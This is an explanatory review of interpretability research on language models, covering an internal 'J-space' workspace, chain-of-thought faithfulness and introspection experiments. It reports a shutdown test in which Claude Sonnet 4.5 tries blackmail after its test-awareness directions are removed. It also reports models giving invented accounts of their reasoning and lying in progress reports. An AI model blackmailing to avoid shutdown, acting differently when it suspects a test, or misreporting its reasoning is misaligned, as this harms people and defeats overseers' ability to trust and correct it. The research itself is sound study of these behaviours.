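Arithmetic gives a clearer view of the steps. Asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing anything first. The lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. On the same sum, the researchers changed the intermediate steps in Sonnet 4.5, and each of these changes made the new answer the model's top choice:

| Step replaced | Replacement | What the rest of the sum then gives | New answer |
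|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The number 63 led to 70 in one place and 133 in another, so the model can't just have associated 63 with one answer. It carried out the remaining operations on whatever number it was given. But replacing the 4 or the 17 made almost no difference, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, perhaps through the kind of narrow numerical rules that other researchers found in Llama 3.

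Nanda was especially impressed by an example involving a decision instead of a fact. Claude read a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two reversed the answer in both cases. Nanda saw no good reason for a model to represent "switch" at a full stop if it were only predicting the next token.

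An unspoken judgement can also affect a much longer reply. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Early in the prompt, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". In 180 attempts, the model never tried blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, it tried blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts. It also called the situation a test less often in its written reasoning, 3% of the time instead of 71%.

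This is like changing the murderer in a detective story and watching the clues change, because Claude represented a fact about its whole situation. However, Claude wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so part of the effect may have come through that text. In most attempts it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

### One country, many questions

Global workspace theory, an account of the human brain, inspired the experiments. According to this theory, many specialised systems work separately and unconsciously, and we become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. If the J-space works similarly, one representation should serve many tasks, as the higher-order hypothesis also requires.

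The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent. They made the same change each time, and Claude answered with the facts for China. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, that change should have altered at most one answer.

Other subjects gave weaker results. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or in 101 when the researchers made it twice as strong. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 cases for countries, 34 of the 96 for months and animals combined, and none of the 48 for number words.

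Swaps tended to fail when the lens had shown little sign of the original word. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for number words. The country results are good evidence for a shared representation, but they don't show that every concept has one. Countries are also convenient to test because so many facts are associated with each one.

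The model's weights provide more general evidence. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much each layer's multilayer perceptron amplifies different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it did not similarly amplify directions taken from single neurons. We would expect this if many parts of the network use the J-space, though strong connections alone don't show what those parts do with it.

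### Knowing that a passage is Spanish

The researchers next looked for tasks that depend on the same information but don't need the J-space. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its states at the question's tokens. When asked about the passage's language, a famous author in that language, and the currency used before the euro, Claude answered French, Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and the franc instead of the peseta.

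Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, but Claude used it in only some of them.

Surface language modelling may well explain much of Claude's fluency. The passage was still in Spanish, and a model that continues a text can copy the language from the words in front of it, as Claude seems to do. A question about authors gives it less to copy. But surface language modelling doesn't explain why changing one unspoken word altered the author, the greeting and the currency together.

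In another experiment, a variant of Anthropic's earlier line-break task, Claude had to continue a passage with line breaks at regular intervals. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

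The fact that the line break did not move is weak evidence alone, because swapping numbers that are hardly present in the J-space should have very little effect. But the experiment shows, across eleven passages, that Claude can count characters without using the J-space and can bring the count into it when a question requires it.

A third comparison tests for something like people's ability to imagine a thing without confusing it with what they see. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "Python" became much stronger in the J-space, but there was barely any change in the reading of a probe that used only the rest of the state to distinguish real Python from JavaScript. Real Python code changed the probe's reading a great deal. The same thing happened with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

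### Doing a sum while copying a sentence

In the proposed test, a model counts letters while writing about a poet. Gurnee and colleagues tried an easier version, in which Claude copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

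It's not clear how far Claude was following the instruction, because just mentioning a sum or a topic in the prompt brought it into the J-space nearly as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude that the topic was irrelevant made it appear less often, but forbidding Claude to think about it made little difference. Claude therefore seems to have some control over what enters the J-space, but to control it poorly.

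Claude also had some trouble doing two extra tasks at once. When it had to do the sum and think about citrus fruits while copying, the answer appeared strongly in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only extra task. Words for fruit were usually missing at tokens where the answer appeared.

The lens shows that the model computed the answer while it wrote about something else, but it doesn't show whether that computation would have improved a later answer.

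### Deleting the J-space

The broadest experiment removed whatever was most active in the J-space. The researchers found the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in each of a range of layers, and set the state's component along them to zero. They left out any direction whose word the intact model ranked most likely to come next, because removing it would have directly damaged the model's output. They tried three strengths, which differed in how many layers they covered.

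The ablation usually changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-hop questions, where the heaviest ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The predictions that did change on ordinary text tended to depend on something a reader would have to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. In these cases, Claude still wrote a plausible next word, but one that would fit almost any text of the same kind.

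They then tried fourteen tasks and compared the damaged Sonnet 4.5 with the intact version and with the smaller Haiku 4.5:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at the heaviest strength | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, picking an answer out of a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, decoding a cipher, completing analogies, trivia questions, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
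| Much less damage when the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics, with written steps and without |

Anthropic's public summary describes a model that "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The results in the table are less clear-cut. Translation and verse clearly depend on skill with language, yet both suffered badly. Scores on multiple-choice questions about law or medicine, which can take a good deal of thought, hardly changed. Anthropic also lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the trivia scores fell.

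The first two rows are better divided by whether the model has to produce the answer or only choose it. In all five tasks where performance survived, the answer is already in the text or is one of a few fixed labels, while the seven where it suffered require an answer that isn't supplied. A damaged model might recognise the right answer but be unable to come up with it, as often happens to people with names. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same trivia questions with four options each. If its score recovered, the ablation would have harmed its ability to produce answers more than its knowledge.

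Some of the damage to translations and sonnets may also come from how the ablation works. It spares the J-lens directions for words that are about to come next, but not those for words that may come later. It could therefore delete a rhyme that the model had planned for the end of a line, which would still be damage to a plan, though a plan about words.

School mathematics is the hardest result for the simpler explanations to account for. A written solution is long and can't be copied from the prompt, so a damaged model has many chances to make a mistake. If the ablation only added noise to each step, or only made it hard to produce new text, writing out the steps should not have helped so much. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space.

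After a lighter ablation, limited to the first third of the middle layers, Claude could still write coherent stories of only slightly lower quality. But its descriptions of characters' feelings became flatter and read more like a log of events. Disturbances of the same size in other directions affected this kind of language much less.

The cleanest comparison with equal damage comes from a smaller intervention, in which the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best carried J-space content from one token to another. This had a small effect on ordinary prediction, changing the model's top choice for the next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. It had a much larger effect on a test in which the researchers insert a concept into the model's states and ask what it notices.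 The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

### The reverse cut

Noise would be a much weaker explanation if researchers could also remove language and leave reasoning intact. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did the first part in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They found language units in 18 models using the same comparison of sentences with nonwords that locates the language network in human brains. Removing these units made the models far worse at language tasks, but removing random units did not.

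They also looked for units that specialise in reasoning or in understanding other people, and found them in some models but not others. The separation may therefore depend on how developers built and trained a model.

Each study supplies one side of a double dissociation, but they used different models and different kinds of damage. A model also has to read a question and write an answer, so one that has lost its language will fail a reasoning test even if it can still reason. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by letting the model read a two-hop question normally and removing its language units only at the last token. If it still ranked "8" far above "6" for the spider after its grammar had collapsed, that would be good evidence that the inference doesn't depend on the units that produce fluent sentences.

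Gurnee and colleagues broke the network's internal states into recognisable features and found that those with little connection to the J-space mostly handle syntax and bookkeeping. One, for example, responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Removing many of these features at once would be a more direct counterpart to deleting the J-space.

### Inner speech or thought?

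The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it can find only what the vocabulary has a word for. One could therefore say that the researchers found words inside the model because they looked only for words. On this view, the J-space is a kind of inner speech, language the model hasn't yet produced, rather than something that comes before language.

Some results are hard to fit with a crude version of this objection. In one experiment, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implied France without naming it, and had to name a different country. The researchers removed the "France" direction from the early part of the middle layers. Over 63 such items, this kind of removal made Claude about five times as likely to name the implied country by mistake. If the direction were simply a push towards saying "France", removing it should have made that mistake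 rarer. Claude had apparently been using the representation to avoid the word. When the task was to name the implied country, the same removal made almost no difference.

The words in the J-space can also be absent from the text or in a different language. When Claude was given the amino-acid letters of a fluorescent protein, its J-space contained words describing what the protein does. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its J-space contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" made Claude answer with the Chinese word for "long". Nanda finds the Chinese example less persuasive than the others because the directions for the same word in two languages are probably similar.

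Even so, the lens lists words without showing how they relate. If it shows "dog", "man" and "bite", it doesn't show who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model may arrange its concepts in ways their method can't detect. The lens also has trouble with longer words, showing "blackmail" only as "black". They built an extended version that covers whole words and short phrases, and used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven while the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*. The model's answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping only the first part of each name did not produce this change.

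They suggest that a model's silent reasoning might be organised around words because words are all it can produce and most of what it takes in. If so, a model that can also generate images might develop a visual part to its workspace. Looking for this would be a useful test, because the inner-speech objection gives no reason to expect a visual part.

Nanda argues that any network that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere, and that it would be efficient to store them in a form many other parts can read. The J-space is an approximation to this working memory. It captures many concepts because so many have names, but it can miss others. For example, a model that works with the number 22 probably has a direction for it, even if it reads and writes the number as two separate digits. On this view, the J-space's link to words comes mainly from the method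 used to find it.

The researchers also tested a prediction of the idea that silent reasoning uses things the model could say. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on honesty when interrupted and asked for one, but didn't train it to behave differently when uninterrupted. They then gave it situations in which a software agent had invented a bug, and asked for a progress report without interrupting it. On a scale where 1 is an outright lie, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and removing 176 directions of this kind raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it doesn't make models dishonest in general.

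In a second test, which used hidden instructions to deceive a user, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Training had evidently also changed something else, or something the list of words missed.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Anthropic also invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark but describe several ways the J-space differs from the workspace in their theory.

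One concerns how information gets in. They argue that entry is all or nothing in the human brain. A faint image either sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity or dies away, and an image exactly at the threshold sets off the burst on only some trials. They found no proof of this in the first version of the study.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the vectors for two country names in different proportions and fed the model the blends in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it lay close to one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. With the most ambiguous blends, the country the model settled on varied from sentence to sentence.

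This looks much like what the theory predicts, but the rest of the state also became sharply divided a few layers later, so the switch may be something middle layers do in general. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider all-or-none entry fully demonstrated.

They also noted that 25 active concepts is a lot compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. The difference was smaller in further tests, where Claude read a list of unrelated words and only about six were present in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any single layer. The count of 25 is higher partly because it includes groups of related words, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean", that together stand for a single topic.

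Recurrence is the missing feature that matters most for a thinking machine. In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, which can keep a thought going for as long as someone attends to it. Dehaene and Naccache call the near absence of recurrence in the model a key difference. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a deep network can do the same work as a loop for as many steps as it has layers. After that, it has to write something down and read it back.

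None of this changes how to interpret the swaps or the ablations, because their interpretation doesn't depend on a theory of the workspace. But it does limit the kind of thought they could reveal. A person can think silently about a problem for an hour, while a model's silent work on each token ends after a fixed number of layers.

### Outside Anthropic

Nearly all of these experiments used Claude, and most of the researchers work on the model they are studying. They published their code and an online version of the lens for open models, so other people can try the method on other models.

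Nanda reports that his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B confirmed the core claims. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, though he says he already suspected this and didn't need much convincing. He is not persuaded of every detail about its structure, and thinks some of them may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He takes no strong position on whether the memory resembles the workspace in the brain.

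His review also includes an early result of his own. When Qwen reads an ambiguous sentence, the lens shows Chinese characters for phrases such as "what does this mean", and these seem to affect how the model interprets the sentence. If the result holds up, it would be an example of the model representing something about its own task, not just an intermediate fact it needs to reach an answer.

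## What models report about their own reasoning

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes also found that it adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, rather than by adding the ones and carrying to the tens as children learn at school. One route uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a stored fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

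The researchers then asked Claude how it had got its answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, but nothing in the researchers' trace of the sum looked like carrying.

Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, whatever method the network ended up using. Its explanations imitate the ones people write, which describe carrying the one. Claude would probably have said it carried the one whichever way it had added, so its account is hardly evidence of the method it used.

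A model can give a false report of a sophisticated process. Claude's features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in texts that never mention addition. In one list of academic citations, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude first had to work out that the citation required a sum, and then used an addition routine that it can't describe.

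The researchers' trace has gaps, so it could have missed a carrying step. Their question was also ambiguous, since a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants a method that the class can check. Claude gave such a method but mistakenly presented it as what it had just done.

A model's report about its reasoning is evidence if the report would have been different had the reasoning been different. To test this, researchers change something that affects the answer and check whether the report changes too.

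### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test a model's account of its reasoning by changing the question. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

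At these rates, silence says little. Suppose a hint affects the answer in half of all cases, and a model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it mattered is

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

so reading the whole chain of thought has lowered our estimate only from 50% to 43%. At R1's rate it would fall to 38%.

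Omission is a less serious fault than fabrication, and the steps a model does write may still have contributed to its answer. But researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several warning signs, including giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing for it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the names are swapped. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were also much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that test used only one kind of hint.

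In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how these models learn. Training mostly rewards a reasoning model for the right final answer. Staying on topic and avoiding false statements tend to help, but nothing rewards the model for being brief or for saying so as soon as it reaches a conclusion.

### What the written steps are for

A model's written reasoning can relate to its answer in three ways. It can be part of the computation, as in long multiplication, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. It can accompany a computation that happens elsewhere in the network. Or it can justify an answer the model has already reached.

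Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes did the calculation it wrote down and sometimes worked backwards from an answer the user suggested. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. A trace of its internal computation showed it working out the root of 64, and it got this step right whatever final answer the user suggested. Another problem required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. When the user claimed to have got 4, Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, Claude's working led to that one instead. When the user didn't suggest an answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

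Researchers can try to tell the three roles apart by cutting the text short, by editing it, or by changing an answer that the model seems to hold internally:

| Role of the text | Stop it early | Change one step | Change the answer held internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the computation | Answer gets worse | Answer follows the changed step | No settled answer to change yet |
| Accompanies a computation | Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer changes, but the text need not |
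| Justifies a settled answer | Answer survives | Answer survives | Text argues for the new answer |

Models need to reason in writing to do well on some tasks. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The model was right 17.8% of the time when it had to answer at once, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% of the time when it reasoned in writing first.

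Changing the written reasoning doesn't always change the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, in which models could still reach the correct answer after researchers had cut their reasoning short or added errors to it. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models don't rely on the text. A model that is stopped early may finish the problem silently, even if it would otherwise have used the written steps. Tests that forbid written steps show that models can sometimes do this.

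A model may also answer correctly despite an inserted error because it read the text carefully. Suppose the edited reasoning contains "7 × 8 = 54" and the next step is to add 10. If the model answers 64, it used the text. If it answers 66, it either ignored the text or noticed the mistake and corrected it. An edit is more informative when the model can't quickly check the changed step.

Only the last column of the table separates accompaniment from justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to find a model's answer before its reasoning starts. The researchers took the model's internal state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gave them a direction for the answer. They had shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the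 direction couldn't just stand for a letter. According to Han and colleagues, the researchers could both decode such answers in advance and steer them. If steering before the first word of reasoning made a model write an argument for the opposite answer, it would be hard to say that the argument had produced the answer.

### Answers that can be read early

Boppana and colleagues followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final choice from an unfinished chain:

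1. A probe read the model's internal states. It could combine information from all the tokens so far, because simple probes on a single token did little better than chance.
2. The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer.
3. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, where 0 means the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two figures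 were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. From the end of the prompt onward, the probe had predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative because the text reads as if the model were still deciding.

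Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The researchers trained the probe to predict the answer as early as possible. But they told Gemini to give no answer if the text didn't yet support one, so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. A confident first guess is also different from a settled answer, since a student who is 90% sure is still thinking when they check the other options.

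When R1 answered a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed, so the 90% reading did not reflect a final decision.

More generally, R1's signs of doubt seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 chains on the recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in those chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the researchers found no consistent order between these steps and changes in the probe's output, as either could come first.

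An early reading can also reflect the next word rather than the final answer. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a key and is about to write "It could be Ben". Its internal state must contain something about Ben because "Ben" is the next word, so a probe may pick up Ben whether or not the model ends up choosing him. Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes on the same states, one to find the next name and one to find the final answer. They used the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in puzzles it went on to solve. The next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, compared with about 19% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer and 86% one token before.

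This doesn't account for the results on recall questions. When Han and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, the probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. They had also changed the model and the type of probe, so they can't tell which change reversed the result, but it fits the idea that an answer is often available early when the model only has to recall it.

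*Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can act or abstain, and found that its decision formed late. One quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe did no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, the probe could separate the two decisions almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because it might have been reading a conclusion the model had already written down. The earlier failures are more useful. They suggest that this model wasn't using its reasoning to justify a choice it had made at the start.

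### An idea placed in the network

The difficulty with all these reports is that nobody knows exactly what the model was thinking. An experiment that Anthropic's Jack Lindsey first published in 2025 gets around this by putting the thought there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Record the model's internal state as it prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for other words. What remains is a direction for bread.
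2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network.
3. Add the bread direction to its internal state, or leave the state alone.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

When Lindsey injected a thought into Claude Opus 4.1, the model said it noticed the thought and identified it correctly about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength he found. When he injected nothing, Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. A real false-alarm rate of 1% could easily produce that result, but even then a report of a thought would be about 20 times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is nearly worthless as evidence, because Opus 4.1 missed most of the injections.

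The model also had to report the thought before writing the word, so that the report couldn't depend on reading its own output. Anthropic contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, an earlier model that researchers steered to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. It seemed to notice its obsession only after mentioning the bridge repeatedly, when anyone reading the conversation could have drawn the same conclusion. In one of Lindsey's failed trials, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that something was odd.

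Asking a model the yes-or-no question of whether it notices an unusual thought is a better test than asking what it is thinking about. If researchers push the model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely next word. To say that it has noticed an unusual thought, the model has to do something more with the change to its state. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents the thought as a thought.

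In another experiment, he set Claude's reply to a sentence to an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that, without mentioning injected thoughts. Claude normally said that the word was an accident. It was more likely to say that the word was intentional if he had added the direction for bread to its internal state before the word appeared, but not if he added it afterward. Claude evidently consulted an earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own. It also invented a reason for having said "bread", much as it invented the carried 1. The same reply can therefore contain a claim that depends on the model's internal state and an invented explanation that doesn't.

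### Detecting a disturbance and guessing

Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. This test addresses the simplest objection, that injecting a direction makes models say "yes".

Critics reply that counting answers can hide a bias. *Introspection or confusion?*, an online post, argues that any strong disturbance makes a model less sure of its "no". Imagine that the model's score for "yes" is 5 points below its score for "no" on the question about thoughts, and 12 points below on a question with an obvious answer. Now suppose a disturbance raises both differences by 4 points, to −1 and −8. With the usual formula,

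P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

the chance of "yes" rises from 0.7% to 27% on the first question, but stays below 0.1% on the second. The model would seem to have noticed something even though the disturbance affected both questions equally.

Small models seem to work like this. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the shift on the question about thoughts with the shift on a factual question across 40 combinations of layer and strength, and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection or entropy?* traced the shifts in 14 open models to how confident each model had been in its answer beforehand. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning* adds that much larger models may differ.

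There is some evidence that models detect injected concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the model was asked about its thoughts, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, even when the model ended up saying no. On plain factual questions, it made "yes" less likely. A general drift towards "yes" would have affected both kinds of question in the same direction.

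Stranger control questions gave less clear results. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, 29% of the time it also claimed to feel as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though both rates were lower than for the real question. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its "yes" at those layers was not a report about itself.

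*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests the bias objection in another way. If detection were just a push along one "yes" direction, a change that triggered it would no longer do so when reversed. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B could usually detect and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported a thought both times. The researchers traced detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that otherwise make the model say no.

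That suggests a model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept, as Lederman and Mahowald argue. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections but identified the right concept at most 14% of the time. Its wrong guesses were "apple" in 75% of cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When wrong, the models defaulted to common, concrete and pleasant words. If they had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been close to the injected concept, such as "toast" for "bread".

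On this account, the correct names come from steering itself. A model steered towards bread is likely to output "bread" whenever it names a concept. In one experiment, the researchers had the model output the concept word before they asked their question. This improved naming much more than detection of the injection, which suggests that the two are separate processes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that naming relies mostly on different, later layers than detection does. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

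Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, think that a model can report something about which concept was injected, not just that one was. They injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and measured how much its reports revealed about which one. With a helpful prompt, the reports carried 1.05 bits of information, out of the 3.17 needed to identify the concept every time. Reports that showed only that something had been injected would carry zero. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the matching word more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything, and the test doesn't separate this effect from recognition.

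A commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggests asking about a concept that the researchers did not inject. If they inject "bread" and ask whether the model detects a thought about the ocean, a model that can detect only that something was injected might say yes, while a model that can identify the concept should say no. Comparing these trials with ones in which the question names the right concept would test whether the answer depends on what was injected, without requiring the model to produce a word that steering has already made likely.

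Training also affects whether models report anything. The base version of Gemma3-27B, before its developers turned it into a chatbot, claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not researchers had injected one. The chatbot gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of fairly weak injections. When researchers removed the direction that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8% and gave false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection in their model from 0.3% to 39.9% just by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. So when a chatbot denies that anything is going on inside it, it may be repeating something it learned to say, as it does when it describes adding numbers by carrying the one.

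Developers could also train models to give better reports. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that even much smaller models can reliably learn to detect steering. Such training needs examples where researchers already know what is in the network because they put it there themselves. To check reports of reasoning that arises naturally, researchers would still have to compare them with an independent measurement, such as the J-space, which the 2026 study found to be involved in reports of injected concepts.
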